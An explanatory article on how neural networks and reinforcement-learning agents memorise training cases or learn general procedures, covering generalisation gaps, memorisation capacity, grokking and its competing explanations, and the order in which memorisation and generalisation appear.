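# Memorised solutions and general procedures in trained agents: how far learning extends beyond the training situations

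## What it means to memorise a solution and to learn a general one

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to examples or feedback, instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Such a program can do well on its training material in two ways. It can memorise what to do in each case it was trained on, or it can generalise by learning a method that also works in new cases. Which of these it has done determines what the program is useful for afterwards, but training results alone do not show this.

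Suppose a program has to find its way out of mazes on an 8-by-8 grid. At every turn it receives a picture of the maze, including its own position and the exit, and moves up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit in time and 0 for running out of time. It practises repeatedly on five mazes, always from the same starting squares. It could collect every reward by storing a list of moves for each maze and playing back the list for the maze in the picture. It could also do so by using the walls in the picture to work out a route to the exit. On a sixth maze, the second method still works, but the first has no list to use, and playing back an old one mostly moves the program into walls.

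The program is an agent, which is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and is judged by the outcome. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes, so the example contrasts two policies, playback and route-finding. The environment is the world, game or software setting in which the agent acts, and each maze is one level of it. The training distribution is the range of situations from which training cases are drawn, along with their frequencies. Here, the process that generates the mazes determines it. A held-out test uses mazes that the experimenter sets aside until after training. Researchers often study agents much like this one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent sees a small colour image of an 8-by-8 maze, gains 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 on every other step. It meets a new maze in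 each episode, so a stored list of moves would be useless.

The usual yardstick is the generalisation gap, performance on training cases minus performance on held-out cases. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a policy π as a difference of average rewards:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = R_{\text{train}}(\pi) - R_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

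Suppose the experimenter tests both policies on 100 held-out mazes. Playback escapes from 6 of them by luck, so its gap is 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94. The route-finder escapes from 98, so its gap is 0.02. A small gap can be misleading, however. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that moves at random will probably also have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere, and that a test set easier than the training set can hide a real weakness. Experimenters therefore need to report held-out performance as well as the gap. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-style game scored near the maximum on that level but often scored worse than random play on other levels.

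Experiments with maze agents show the same split. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes of three kinds. Training reward reached the optimum in every case. Reward on held-out mazes rose with the number of training mazes and fell as the mazes got harder, and agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on all three kinds. The researchers then randomly flipped the reward of each object in the training mazes, so that an object worth collecting in one maze could be worth avoiding in another. Agents with few training mazes still scored close to the maximum, which they could only do by remembering each maze separately. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used mazes up to 25 cells wide in which the agent saw only the 9-by-9 patch around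 it, and found a sizeable gap between training and test performance even after training on 20,000 mazes.

The maze agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, typically go through other kinds of training first. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests. All of these adjust the network's parameters, or weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Each uses a different training signal, so what a model might memorise also differs: a passage of text in pretraining, an example answer in fine-tuning, or a sequence of actions that happened to earn reward in reinforcement learning.

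### Two definitions, and where they come apart

The maze example suggests a definition by behaviour. A memorised solution is stored behaviour tied to particular training cases, which gives no help on new ones. A general procedure gives right answers on at least some cases outside training too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this exact for a single training case *i*:

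$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

Removing the third of the five mazes from training and then retraining lowers playback's success rate on that maze from 100% to 6%, which is due to luck, so mem is 0.94. Route-finding's success rate hardly changes. Feldman counts a case as memorised when its mem exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. In expectation, the average mem over the training set equals the generalisation gap, so a large gap means that the learner has memorised a good share of its cases.

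The other definition is about internal workings, where memorising means storing each case separately and a general procedure is one computation that many cases share. Researchers can now partly check this directly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split a language model's weights into components and ranked them by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. Each memorised passage depends on a very sharp direction, but that direction differs between passages, so the memorising directions are nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many passages. Directions that many inputs share keep a steady, moderate curvature. Deleting the flat components from a 7-billion-parameter model suppressed its word-for-word recitation of training text, but also impaired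 arithmetic and recall of facts. Logical reasoning and answering factual questions from a text supplied in the prompt held up. Arithmetic therefore apparently relies on narrow, special-purpose weights much more than reasoning does, and the internal difference looks like a scale from separate storage to shared computation.

The two definitions usually agree, but not always. An 8-by-8 grid allows roughly 10²⁶ mazes in which exactly one path joins any two squares. A table listing the moves for every one of them would pass any held-out test on such mazes, even though it only stores solutions. No real network could hold that table, but in a smaller domain a network might be able to store every solution, so a perfect held-out score there may be weak evidence of how the network works inside.

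A network can also behave as if it has only memorised, even though part of its internal computation is reusable. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes image networks that first fitted entirely random labels, which gave them nothing to generalise, and then trained on new images. In some set-ups the earlier training helped, because the networks had learned reusable structure from the images themselves. In others it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

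A model that can reproduce text from its training data has not necessarily memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs the exact value of 2¹⁰⁰. That value may well have been in its training text, but a model that can do the calculation would produce it anyway. When Morris and colleagues trained models on a large enough body of text with all duplicates removed, the models completed passages from training and passages they had never seen at nearly the same rate.

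### Hard cases

Nearest-neighbour lookup stores every training case and answers a new case with the answer of the most similar stored one. Its training score is perfect by construction, and it also gives right answers to new cases close to old ones. A maze agent that used this method would succeed on a maze that differs from a training maze by one wall off the route, but would fail on nearly every other new maze. The method counts as a general procedure because it applies the same comparison to every case, but it has little reach, meaning how far from its training situations a learned procedure keeps working.

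Language models may do a fair amount of their generalising by analogy to stored examples. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave the model GPT-J invented adjectives and recorded whether it preferred a noun in *-ity* or in *-ness*. They compared its choices with those of two simple models fitted to the same training text, one that learns rules and one that draws analogies to stored words. For adjectives with a regular pattern, such as those ending in *-able* and *-ish*, the two models matched GPT-J equally well, so the results could not be used to distinguish rules from analogy. For *-ous*, where English usage varies, the best analogy model matched GPT-J on 70% of the invented words and the best rule model on 66%. For *-ive* the figures were 69% and 66%, which was not a statistically significant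 difference. For the invented word *pepulative*, for example, the rule model picks *-ity*, while GPT-J picks *-ness*, as does the analogy model that counts how often each word occurs, because of similar words like *manipulativeness*. The margins are modest, but the paper also found that GPT-J is sensitive to the frequency of individual words even where the pattern is regular, which is further evidence of analogy.

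English speakers have to memorise the irregular form *went* because nothing about *go* predicts it. But *went* appears in practically any large text, so a model that has memorised it will do equally well on training text and held-out text. The essay *The generalization phase diagram* uses French conjugation to argue that comparing training and test scores will never expose this kind of memorisation. Linguists have argued since the 1980s over how people produce irregular forms. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts that Pinker and Prince proposed a general rule for regular verbs and a separate memory lookup for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell add in a footnote that the lookup can be recast as a rule that applies in one specific context. *Are we there yet?* (2019) attributes to Pinker and Prince the view that memorised forms occasionally extend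 to new verbs by analogy.

Whether knowing *went* counts as memorised or general depends largely on what counts as a case. It helps with endless new sentences but with no new verbs, so an experimenter who wants to detect that the form is stored has to hold out whole verbs. *The generalization phase diagram* proposes a graded measure, by which a mechanism is more general the more instances it covers relative to its complexity. The regular past-tense rule scores high, a single irregular form scores low, and a stored answer to one training example scores lowest.

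Arithmetic in language models falls somewhere in the middle of that scale. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four models, among them Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models combined many narrow rules of thumb rather than using a table of sums or the column method that children learn. About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, did most of the computation, and most of these followed one such rule. For example, one neuron became active whenever the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made every answer in that range slightly more likely. Enough small increases from unrelated rules make 158 the most likely answer. Each rule covers a great many sums, so this is not case-by-case storage, and the model can correctly answer sums absent from training, although no single rule performs subtraction. The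 experiments used only numbers that the model reads as a single token, up to 1,000 for Llama3-8B, and a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers. By the definitions here, such a collection of rules is a general procedure, but how far it extends depends on which rules training happened to produce.

The last hard case is a model that recognises which known task it faces. Even the playback policy does this to a small degree, since something has to identify the maze before the right list can run. A better version would store a full map of each training maze and find its way from any starting square. *Latent learning* (2025) describes an experiment that can show what such an agent has learned. The agent lives in a fixed set of mazes with 20 objects in each, and during training it has to walk to 15 of them. One test uses the same 15 targets from new starting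 squares. Another uses the remaining 5, which the agent has passed many times but never had as a goal. An agent that recognises the maze and knows its way to the practised targets could pass the first test and fail the second, and even perfect maps of the old mazes would not help in an entirely new one. The agent uses the same recognition process across tasks but stores their solutions, so whether it counts as having learned a general solution depends on whether the experimenter held out situations within known tasks or whole tasks. The same ambiguity applies to in-context learning, in which a model improves within one session from examples or feedback, without any change to its weights. A model that does well after three examples may have learned something from them or recognised a task it already knew, and some networks pass through a recognition-only phase during training.

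### How much networks store, and when storing pays

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can generalise well even if it is able to memorise its training set, contrary to the natural assumption until then. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained ordinary image networks on it twice with the same settings, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted 100% of the training labels in both cases. On held-out photographs it scored 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, the rate of blind guessing, after training on the random ones. Random labels took only modestly longer to fit. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of random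 labels.

The same network, trained the same way, memorised when the data contained no pattern and generalised when it did. Classical theory had tied a small generalisation gap to a class of models too simple to fit everything, but these networks were not that simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents this as the central puzzle about generalisation in deep learning. An agent with a perfect training score could therefore have learned either policy in the maze example, even when its network clearly has room to memorise.

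Feldman argued that for many kinds of data, the most accurate learner has to memorise some examples. Photographs of birds, for instance, include a few very common kinds and many rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training set. The learner cannot tell whether such an example comes from a kind that will appear again in the test or is an outlier that never recurs. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, the learner does best to memorise all of these examples, because memorising the outliers does almost no harm and memorising the rest improves accuracy. Feldman estimated the effect for 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them loses roughly 7 percentage points of accuracy.

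The argument holds only if the rest of the data cannot predict the rare label. If a shared pattern covers the rare cases, memorising them gains nothing. Real image collections seem to contain many cases that meet the condition. In follow-up work with Chiyuan Zhang, Feldman identified memorised examples in standard image sets, many of them mislabelled or odd-looking, and found that removing them from training significantly lowered accuracy on new images. Many closely resembled an image in the test set. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that a network that stores the penguin as an exception does not have to change its general representation of birds to fit it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can also combine rare items it has memorised to handle combinations that were not in its training data.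 If that holds widely, memorisation and generalisation conflict less than the maze example suggests.

How much a network can store is a question with a numerical answer, at least for small models. Morris and colleagues treated memorisation as compression: a model has memorised a string to the extent that having the model lets one write the string down in fewer bits than the general pattern of the data already allows. To remove any general pattern they trained models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, every token drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no rule could shorten. For a set of *N* strings, then,

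$$\text{bits memorised} = 704N - \text{code length of the set under the trained model}$$

where the code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the strings. They trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and kept enlarging the set. Small sets the models stored completely. Beyond a certain size the total stopped growing, and that plateau is the capacity. It rose nearly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off near 25 million bits, which is some 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did no storing.

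The figure is a lower bound for these models, because training may not find the best possible use of the weights. It also varies with the method and the models. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, using a different method, was about 2 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same random-data procedure on another family of small transformers and got about 0.78. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models stored individual passages until their capacity was full and then increasingly learned patterns that many passages share. Networks sometimes make this shift only long after they have fitted every training case, which is called grokking.

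The capacity figure was measured on random text, so applying it to the maze agent gives an uncertain estimate. Each move is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to store, and a list of 20 moves takes 40 bits. A network with a million parameters could store about 90,000 such lists at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 20,000 at 0.78, if it used no capacity to tell the mazes apart. At either rate, the lists for five training mazes, or even 10,000, would fit comfortably.

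## How a network moves from memorised answers to a rule

A network with room to store every training case may still replace its stored answers with a general procedure if training goes on long enough. In the standard example, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on arithmetic tables like children's multiplication tables. Each square holds the result of an operation on its row's number and its column's number. The network saw a random share of the squares in training and then had to fill in the rest.

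One table covered division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96, as a clock wraps round after 12. Dividing 5 by 3 gives 34, because 3 × 34 = 102 = 97 + 5. The network received each number as a separate symbol, and the symbols did not show that 34 comes after 33. It was trained on half of the table, which held 4,656 answers, and its roughly 400,000 weights were far more than it needed to store them. It got nearly all of these answers right within about 1,000 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once). On the other half it did hardly better than chance until about step 100,000, and it came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. Anyone who stopped the run at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorised the answers it was trained on.

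The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. Power and colleagues measured this on a table that gives the result of applying one reordering of five objects and then another. When training covered 25–30% of the squares, removing another 1% of the table increased the median time to reach 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% down to 25% makes training about six times as long. The time to fit the training squares barely changed. With much more of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together, so grokking mostly happens close to the smallest amount of data from which the network can generalise. The network did not generalise on every table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it never did so in the time allowed, even with 95% of the squares.

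### The rule inside a network that adds

A high score on held-out examples shows that a network has learned something general, but doesn't show what. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as a clock hand moves around a dial.

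Take 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30°, so 7 sits at 210° and 8 at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. The network holds each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't simply add the angles. It combines the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
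$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 7 o'clock the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.50, and for 8 o'clock the two values swap. The first identity gives (−0.87)(−0.50) − (−0.50)(−0.87) = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 correspond to 90°, which is the correct angle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. On the clock, 3 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, 12 scores 0, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins. In the real network, the score of an answer *c* to *a* + *b* is roughly

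$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and α_k is the weight given to each. Every *k* amounts to a separate clock face on which consecutive numbers lie *k*/113 of a turn apart.

With a single face, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. When *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands 112/113 of a turn from the right answer, almost a full circle, and scores 0.998 where the right answer scores 1. When *k* = 35, the same wrong answer lands nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five faces counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

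Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the error sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. The formula also explained 95% of the variance in the scores. This is good evidence that the network uses one shared computation, as the internal definition of a general procedure requires. The rule fills in every square of this one table, but it doesn't extend to a number that never appeared in training, because that number would have no position on any of the faces.

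Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and fixed attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each token draws on the others, to a constant. The network averaged the two points instead of rotating one by the other. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling that gives 450°, or 3 o'clock again. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because it works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the two numbers lie opposite each other. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the dial, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles at once mostly fixes this. The network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it one circle,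 and 91.4% with three.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final rule, they could follow its growth through training. They measured how well the network did on training pairs with the five frequencies deleted, which shows what storage alone can achieve, and how well it did with only those frequencies, which shows what the rule can achieve. Three phases emerged:

- **Memorisation**, up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The network fits the training pairs, and the five frequencies play no part.
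- **Circuit formation**, up to about epoch 9,400. Held-out accuracy stays low, but deleting the five frequencies does more and more damage on the training pairs, so the rule is gradually taking over answers that the network had stored.
- **Clean-up**, up to about epoch 14,000. The weights behind the stored answers shrink away, and held-out accuracy shoots up.

The sudden jump in the held-out score therefore comes at the end of a long, gradual change. The rule was largely in place thousands of epochs earlier, but the remaining memorised answers apparently still caused errors on new pairs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar last stage inside single neurons, where the weaker frequencies fade until almost nothing but the strongest remains. These are tiny networks trained on one task, although *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports comparable shifts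 in a language model, at different times for different groups of data.

### Why the rule can displace the stored answers

At the end of the memorisation phase the network already answers every training pair correctly, so it isn't obvious why further training should change anything. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, put the change down to weight decay, a common training setting that constantly pulls all weights towards zero. In effect, it adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

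$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on training cases} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ is the list of weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The error term depends on the probability the network gives to the right answer, so it keeps falling as that probability rises from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. But greater confidence generally takes larger weights, which raise the penalty. Training settles where these two effects balance. If two mechanisms inside the network both give the right answers, the one that produces more confidence from smaller weights ends up contributing more to the network's output. Varma and colleagues call such a mechanism more efficient.

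A lookup table has to grow with every case added to it, and a rule does not. In a simplified version of the argument, storing one case at a given level of confidence costs *s* units of penalty, and the rule costs *r* units however many cases there are. For *D* training cases:

$$\text{cost of storage} = sD, \qquad \text{cost of the rule} = r, \qquad D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{r}{s}$$

Suppose *s* is 1 and *r* is 1,700. Storage then has the smaller penalty for 500 cases and the rule has the smaller penalty for 5,000, with the crossover at a critical dataset size of 1,700. The real penalty for storage need not rise in a straight line, as long as it keeps rising. The strength α multiplies both penalties equally, so it should not affect the crossover. The maze agent had ample room for its lists of moves, but under weight decay the growing penalty on them might still lead it to lose them.

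The rule's greater efficiency alone doesn't delay generalisation. The rule must also be slower to learn, so that the network memorises the answers first. Varma and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two competing mechanisms. When both learned at the same speed, held-out performance improved right away, and when the rule was the less efficient of the two, it never replaced memorisation.

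They then tested the theory on real networks, mostly with addition modulo 113. First they measured how large the weights had to be to reach a given confidence, separately for memorising and for the rule. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and others on large parts of the true table, so that they used only the rule. The weight size needed rose with the number of cases in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others, as the theory predicts.

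A more surprising prediction was that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the full table perfectly and continued training it on a small subset, for which it already had every answer right. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. The drop occurred sharply around one subset size, and the results were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking and found it on other tables too. It is the best evidence for their account, since it is hard to see why further training would otherwise replace a rule that still works.

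The researchers also looked for networks stuck between the two solutions. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12–16% of the table), at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on held-out pairs, including one at 83%. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, so these few runs are weaker evidence for it.

Whether a network groks depends on more than the number of training cases. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a network on half of the table for addition modulo 97, but always kept pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 on the same side of the split. The network, settings and number of cases were the same as in an ordinary random split, but grokking disappeared and held-out accuracy stayed low across ten repeats. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%.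 The training half of a random split includes at least one order of about 3,500 different sums, while that of the mirrored split includes only about 2,400, each in both orders. Tian and colleagues conclude that grokking depends on how much information about the task the training cases contain. Their result also fits the argument that it depends on how hard the cases are to memorise, provided that a network can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as a single fact, because the mirrored set would then be easier to memorise.

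### The rival explanation

The million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their account incomplete, and speculate that ordinary training also tends towards solutions with small weights, but more weakly. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation in which the size of the weights is not the cause.

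Their account concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from its input on the way to an answer. A new network has random features. Early in training it can often fit the data by recombining them while hardly altering them, a regime that researchers call lazy. If *w*₀ stands for the starting weights and *w* for the current ones, the output in this regime is close to

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

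The slope ∇f, which measures how the output responds to each weight, stays at its starting value and serves as a fixed set of features. If those features suit the task badly, the network can fit the training cases and still fail on new ones. As training continues to lower the remaining error, the features eventually start to change, which is the rich regime. On this view, the delay in grokking is the time before the network learns useful features.

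Kumar and colleagues had two main pieces of evidence. First, they trained a small network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew larger overall. Second, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights change the output a lot, so the network can fit the data while barely changing its features, whereas a small constant forces the features to change from the start. Adjusting the constant lengthened or removed the delay before generalisation, both in the transformer set-up that Nanda and colleagues had used and in a network that classifies handwritten digits.

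In both theories, a memorising solution comes early and a general one comes late. The theories disagree about why the network switches. Varma and colleagues say it switches because the general solution needs smaller weights, but that cannot explain every case, since one network's weights grew as it grokked.

The need for a minimum amount of data does little to decide between the two explanations. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, also without weight decay, a network learning a quadratic formula never generalised from 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without delay from 500. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) likewise found a critical amount of data under plain gradient descent. Ungrokking is more informative. A network that ungroks already had good features, and slow feature learning gives no obvious reason why it should lose them when some training cases are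 removed, let alone at a threshold that doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Kumar and colleagues also report that the transformer from Nanda and colleagues' work groks even though it leaves the lazy regime soon after training begins. They conclude that the switch from lazy to rich is enough to cause grokking but isn't necessary for it.

The explanations probably describe different parts of the same process. Varma and colleagues do not explain why the rule is slower to learn, and a lazy start would be one reason. Weight decay also disturbs the lazy regime, because it shrinks every weight regardless of its role in the features. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in one transformer by raising weight decay from 1 to 5, then brought it back by raising the output constant from 0.5 to 1.4. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) models training mathematically as a quick fit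 in the lazy regime followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution, with weight decay able to trigger or speed up the switch.

The role of weight decay after grokking is less settled. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), switching it off in a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task lowered accuracy by only 0.009, so the network did not need it to retain the rule. But in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), generalisation broke down again in networks trained without weight decay for about ten million steps, even though the training set had not changed. Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't cover that case.

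### How long the change takes

By 2026, researchers had begun to measure which settings control the timing. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 in 384 configurations, varying the network's width *H*, the fraction *D* of the table used for training, the learning rate η (the size of each weight adjustment) and the weight decay λ. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% held-out accuracy within 150,000 steps. Across those runs, the number of steps needed followed

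$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

In this setting, doubling the share of the table that the network trains on therefore divides the time by about 4. Doubling weight decay divides it by about 1.6, and doubling the width by only 1.2. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time.

In all 14 runs where Kataria tracked the weights through a substantial delay, they shrank between memorising and generalising, as the argument about weight size predicts. The median run ended this period with weights at 42% of their earlier overall size. Nearly every run with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, against fewer than 60% at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical strength of weight decay, the memorised solution is stable and training never leaves it. The experiment can't establish this, because weaker weight decay also slows grokking,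 and some of the failed runs may have needed more than 150,000 steps.

The exponents may not apply to other set-ups. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found that the time to grok was close to inversely proportional to weight decay, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found the same for the delay in one-layer transformers, so doubling weight decay would roughly halve the wait. Kataria's figure pools many settings and includes the time spent memorising, which may explain part of the difference. The formula also doesn't describe what happens close to the minimum amount of data. Kataria's exponent implies that going from 30% of the table to 29% should add about 7% to the training time, but Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40–50% on their table of reorderings.

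More data doesn't always make generalisation faster. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch method, which compares two strings of DNA letters by filling in a table of scores. Each string had five letters, and an answer counted only if all 36 entries in the table were right. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high held-out accuracy with a medium number of training examples, and needed more with the largest sets. In three-digit multiplication, by contrast, extra examples helped at first and then made little difference.

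To see how much the networks were memorising, So and colleagues attached four random bits to every answer, which no rule could predict. With larger training sets, the networks fitted the 36-entry tables before they had memorised the four bits. Held-out accuracy was already climbing by then, so the networks were learning the rule and storing individual answers at the same time. Near the point where generalisation first became possible, adding examples could shorten the time needed to fit the whole training set, presumably because a half-learned rule already covered many of the new cases. Memorising the random bits, however, took longer with more examples.

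To look for the cause of the slowdown, So and colleagues used a simpler task, a row of 20 cells that are each 0 or 1. Under the update known as Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. When zeros and ones are equally common, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so a network gets no benefit from learning half of the rule. If 70% of the cells are ones, a cell becomes 1 about 30% of the time when its left neighbour is 1, and about 70% of the time when its left neighbour is 0. The network can start by learning this partial pattern. Small random samples contain weak imbalances of this kind by chance, and the imbalances shrink as the sample grows.

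When So and colleagues chose training rows with 13 to 15 ones, the networks learned Rule 90 in far fewer updates at the larger dataset sizes, even though the test rows were still evenly mixed. In a separate comparison with 2,000 examples, removing the chance patterns from the first update made the networks slower to fit the training set. The make-up of a training set can therefore matter as much as its size, at least for how soon the rule appears. So and colleagues did not measure such partial patterns in the DNA task, and they can't yet predict which tasks will show a slowdown or how much data would be best.

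## Whether memorisation always comes first

Memorisation can happen before, after or while a network learns a general procedure. Researchers have observed all three orders, sometimes more than one of them on the same task. In the grokking experiments, the network seems to store its training answers first and find the rule later. In other cases, the network first learns simple patterns that many cases share, and only afterwards stores the exceptions. Stored answers and general procedures can also develop together and compete to determine the network's output.

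### Shared patterns first, exceptions later

The classic evidence against the two-stage story comes from networks that label images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR10, and replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. If 40% of the labels are random and there are ten classes, a network that has learned only what each class looks like will match about 64% of the training labels, which is the 60% that are still correct plus a tenth of the rest by luck. To get much beyond that, it has to store individual images. They found that accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

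They also trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random start and for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When random noise replaced the images, the examples' error rates differed about as much as chance would produce. If the network were storing cases one by one, all of them should be equally easy, so the uneven result on real data suggests that it was using shared patterns from the first pass. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels but barely reduced accuracy on real images.

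Random labels are an extreme exception, because memorising them can only do harm. If the cases learned late are rare but genuine, Feldman's argument about rare kinds of bird implies that memorising those cases should raise held-out accuracy.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, follow the same order without any false labels. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained a 4-million-parameter network on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. It began to produce good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies of training photographs appeared later, after a time that grew in proportion to the size *n* of the training set:

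$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000 \text{ steps}, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n \text{ steps}$$

With 1,000 photographs, copying therefore starts at about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 it starts at about 3 million. On these figures, a network trained on fewer than roughly 330 photographs would start copying before it could produce good new faces. Larger sets also delayed copying when every network had seen each photograph equally often, so fewer repeats per photograph cannot fully explain the delay.

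*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same proportional delay and concludes that practical training runs end long before memorisation would begin. This conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule, because Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

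### A race between storing and generalising

On some tasks, whether a network memorises before it generalises depends on its size. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how long small transformers took to learn division modulo a prime from half of the table, up to 99% accuracy on the other half, and how long they took to fit random answers that carried the same number of bits. Larger networks memorised the division table before they generalised. Smaller ones generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store every training answer.

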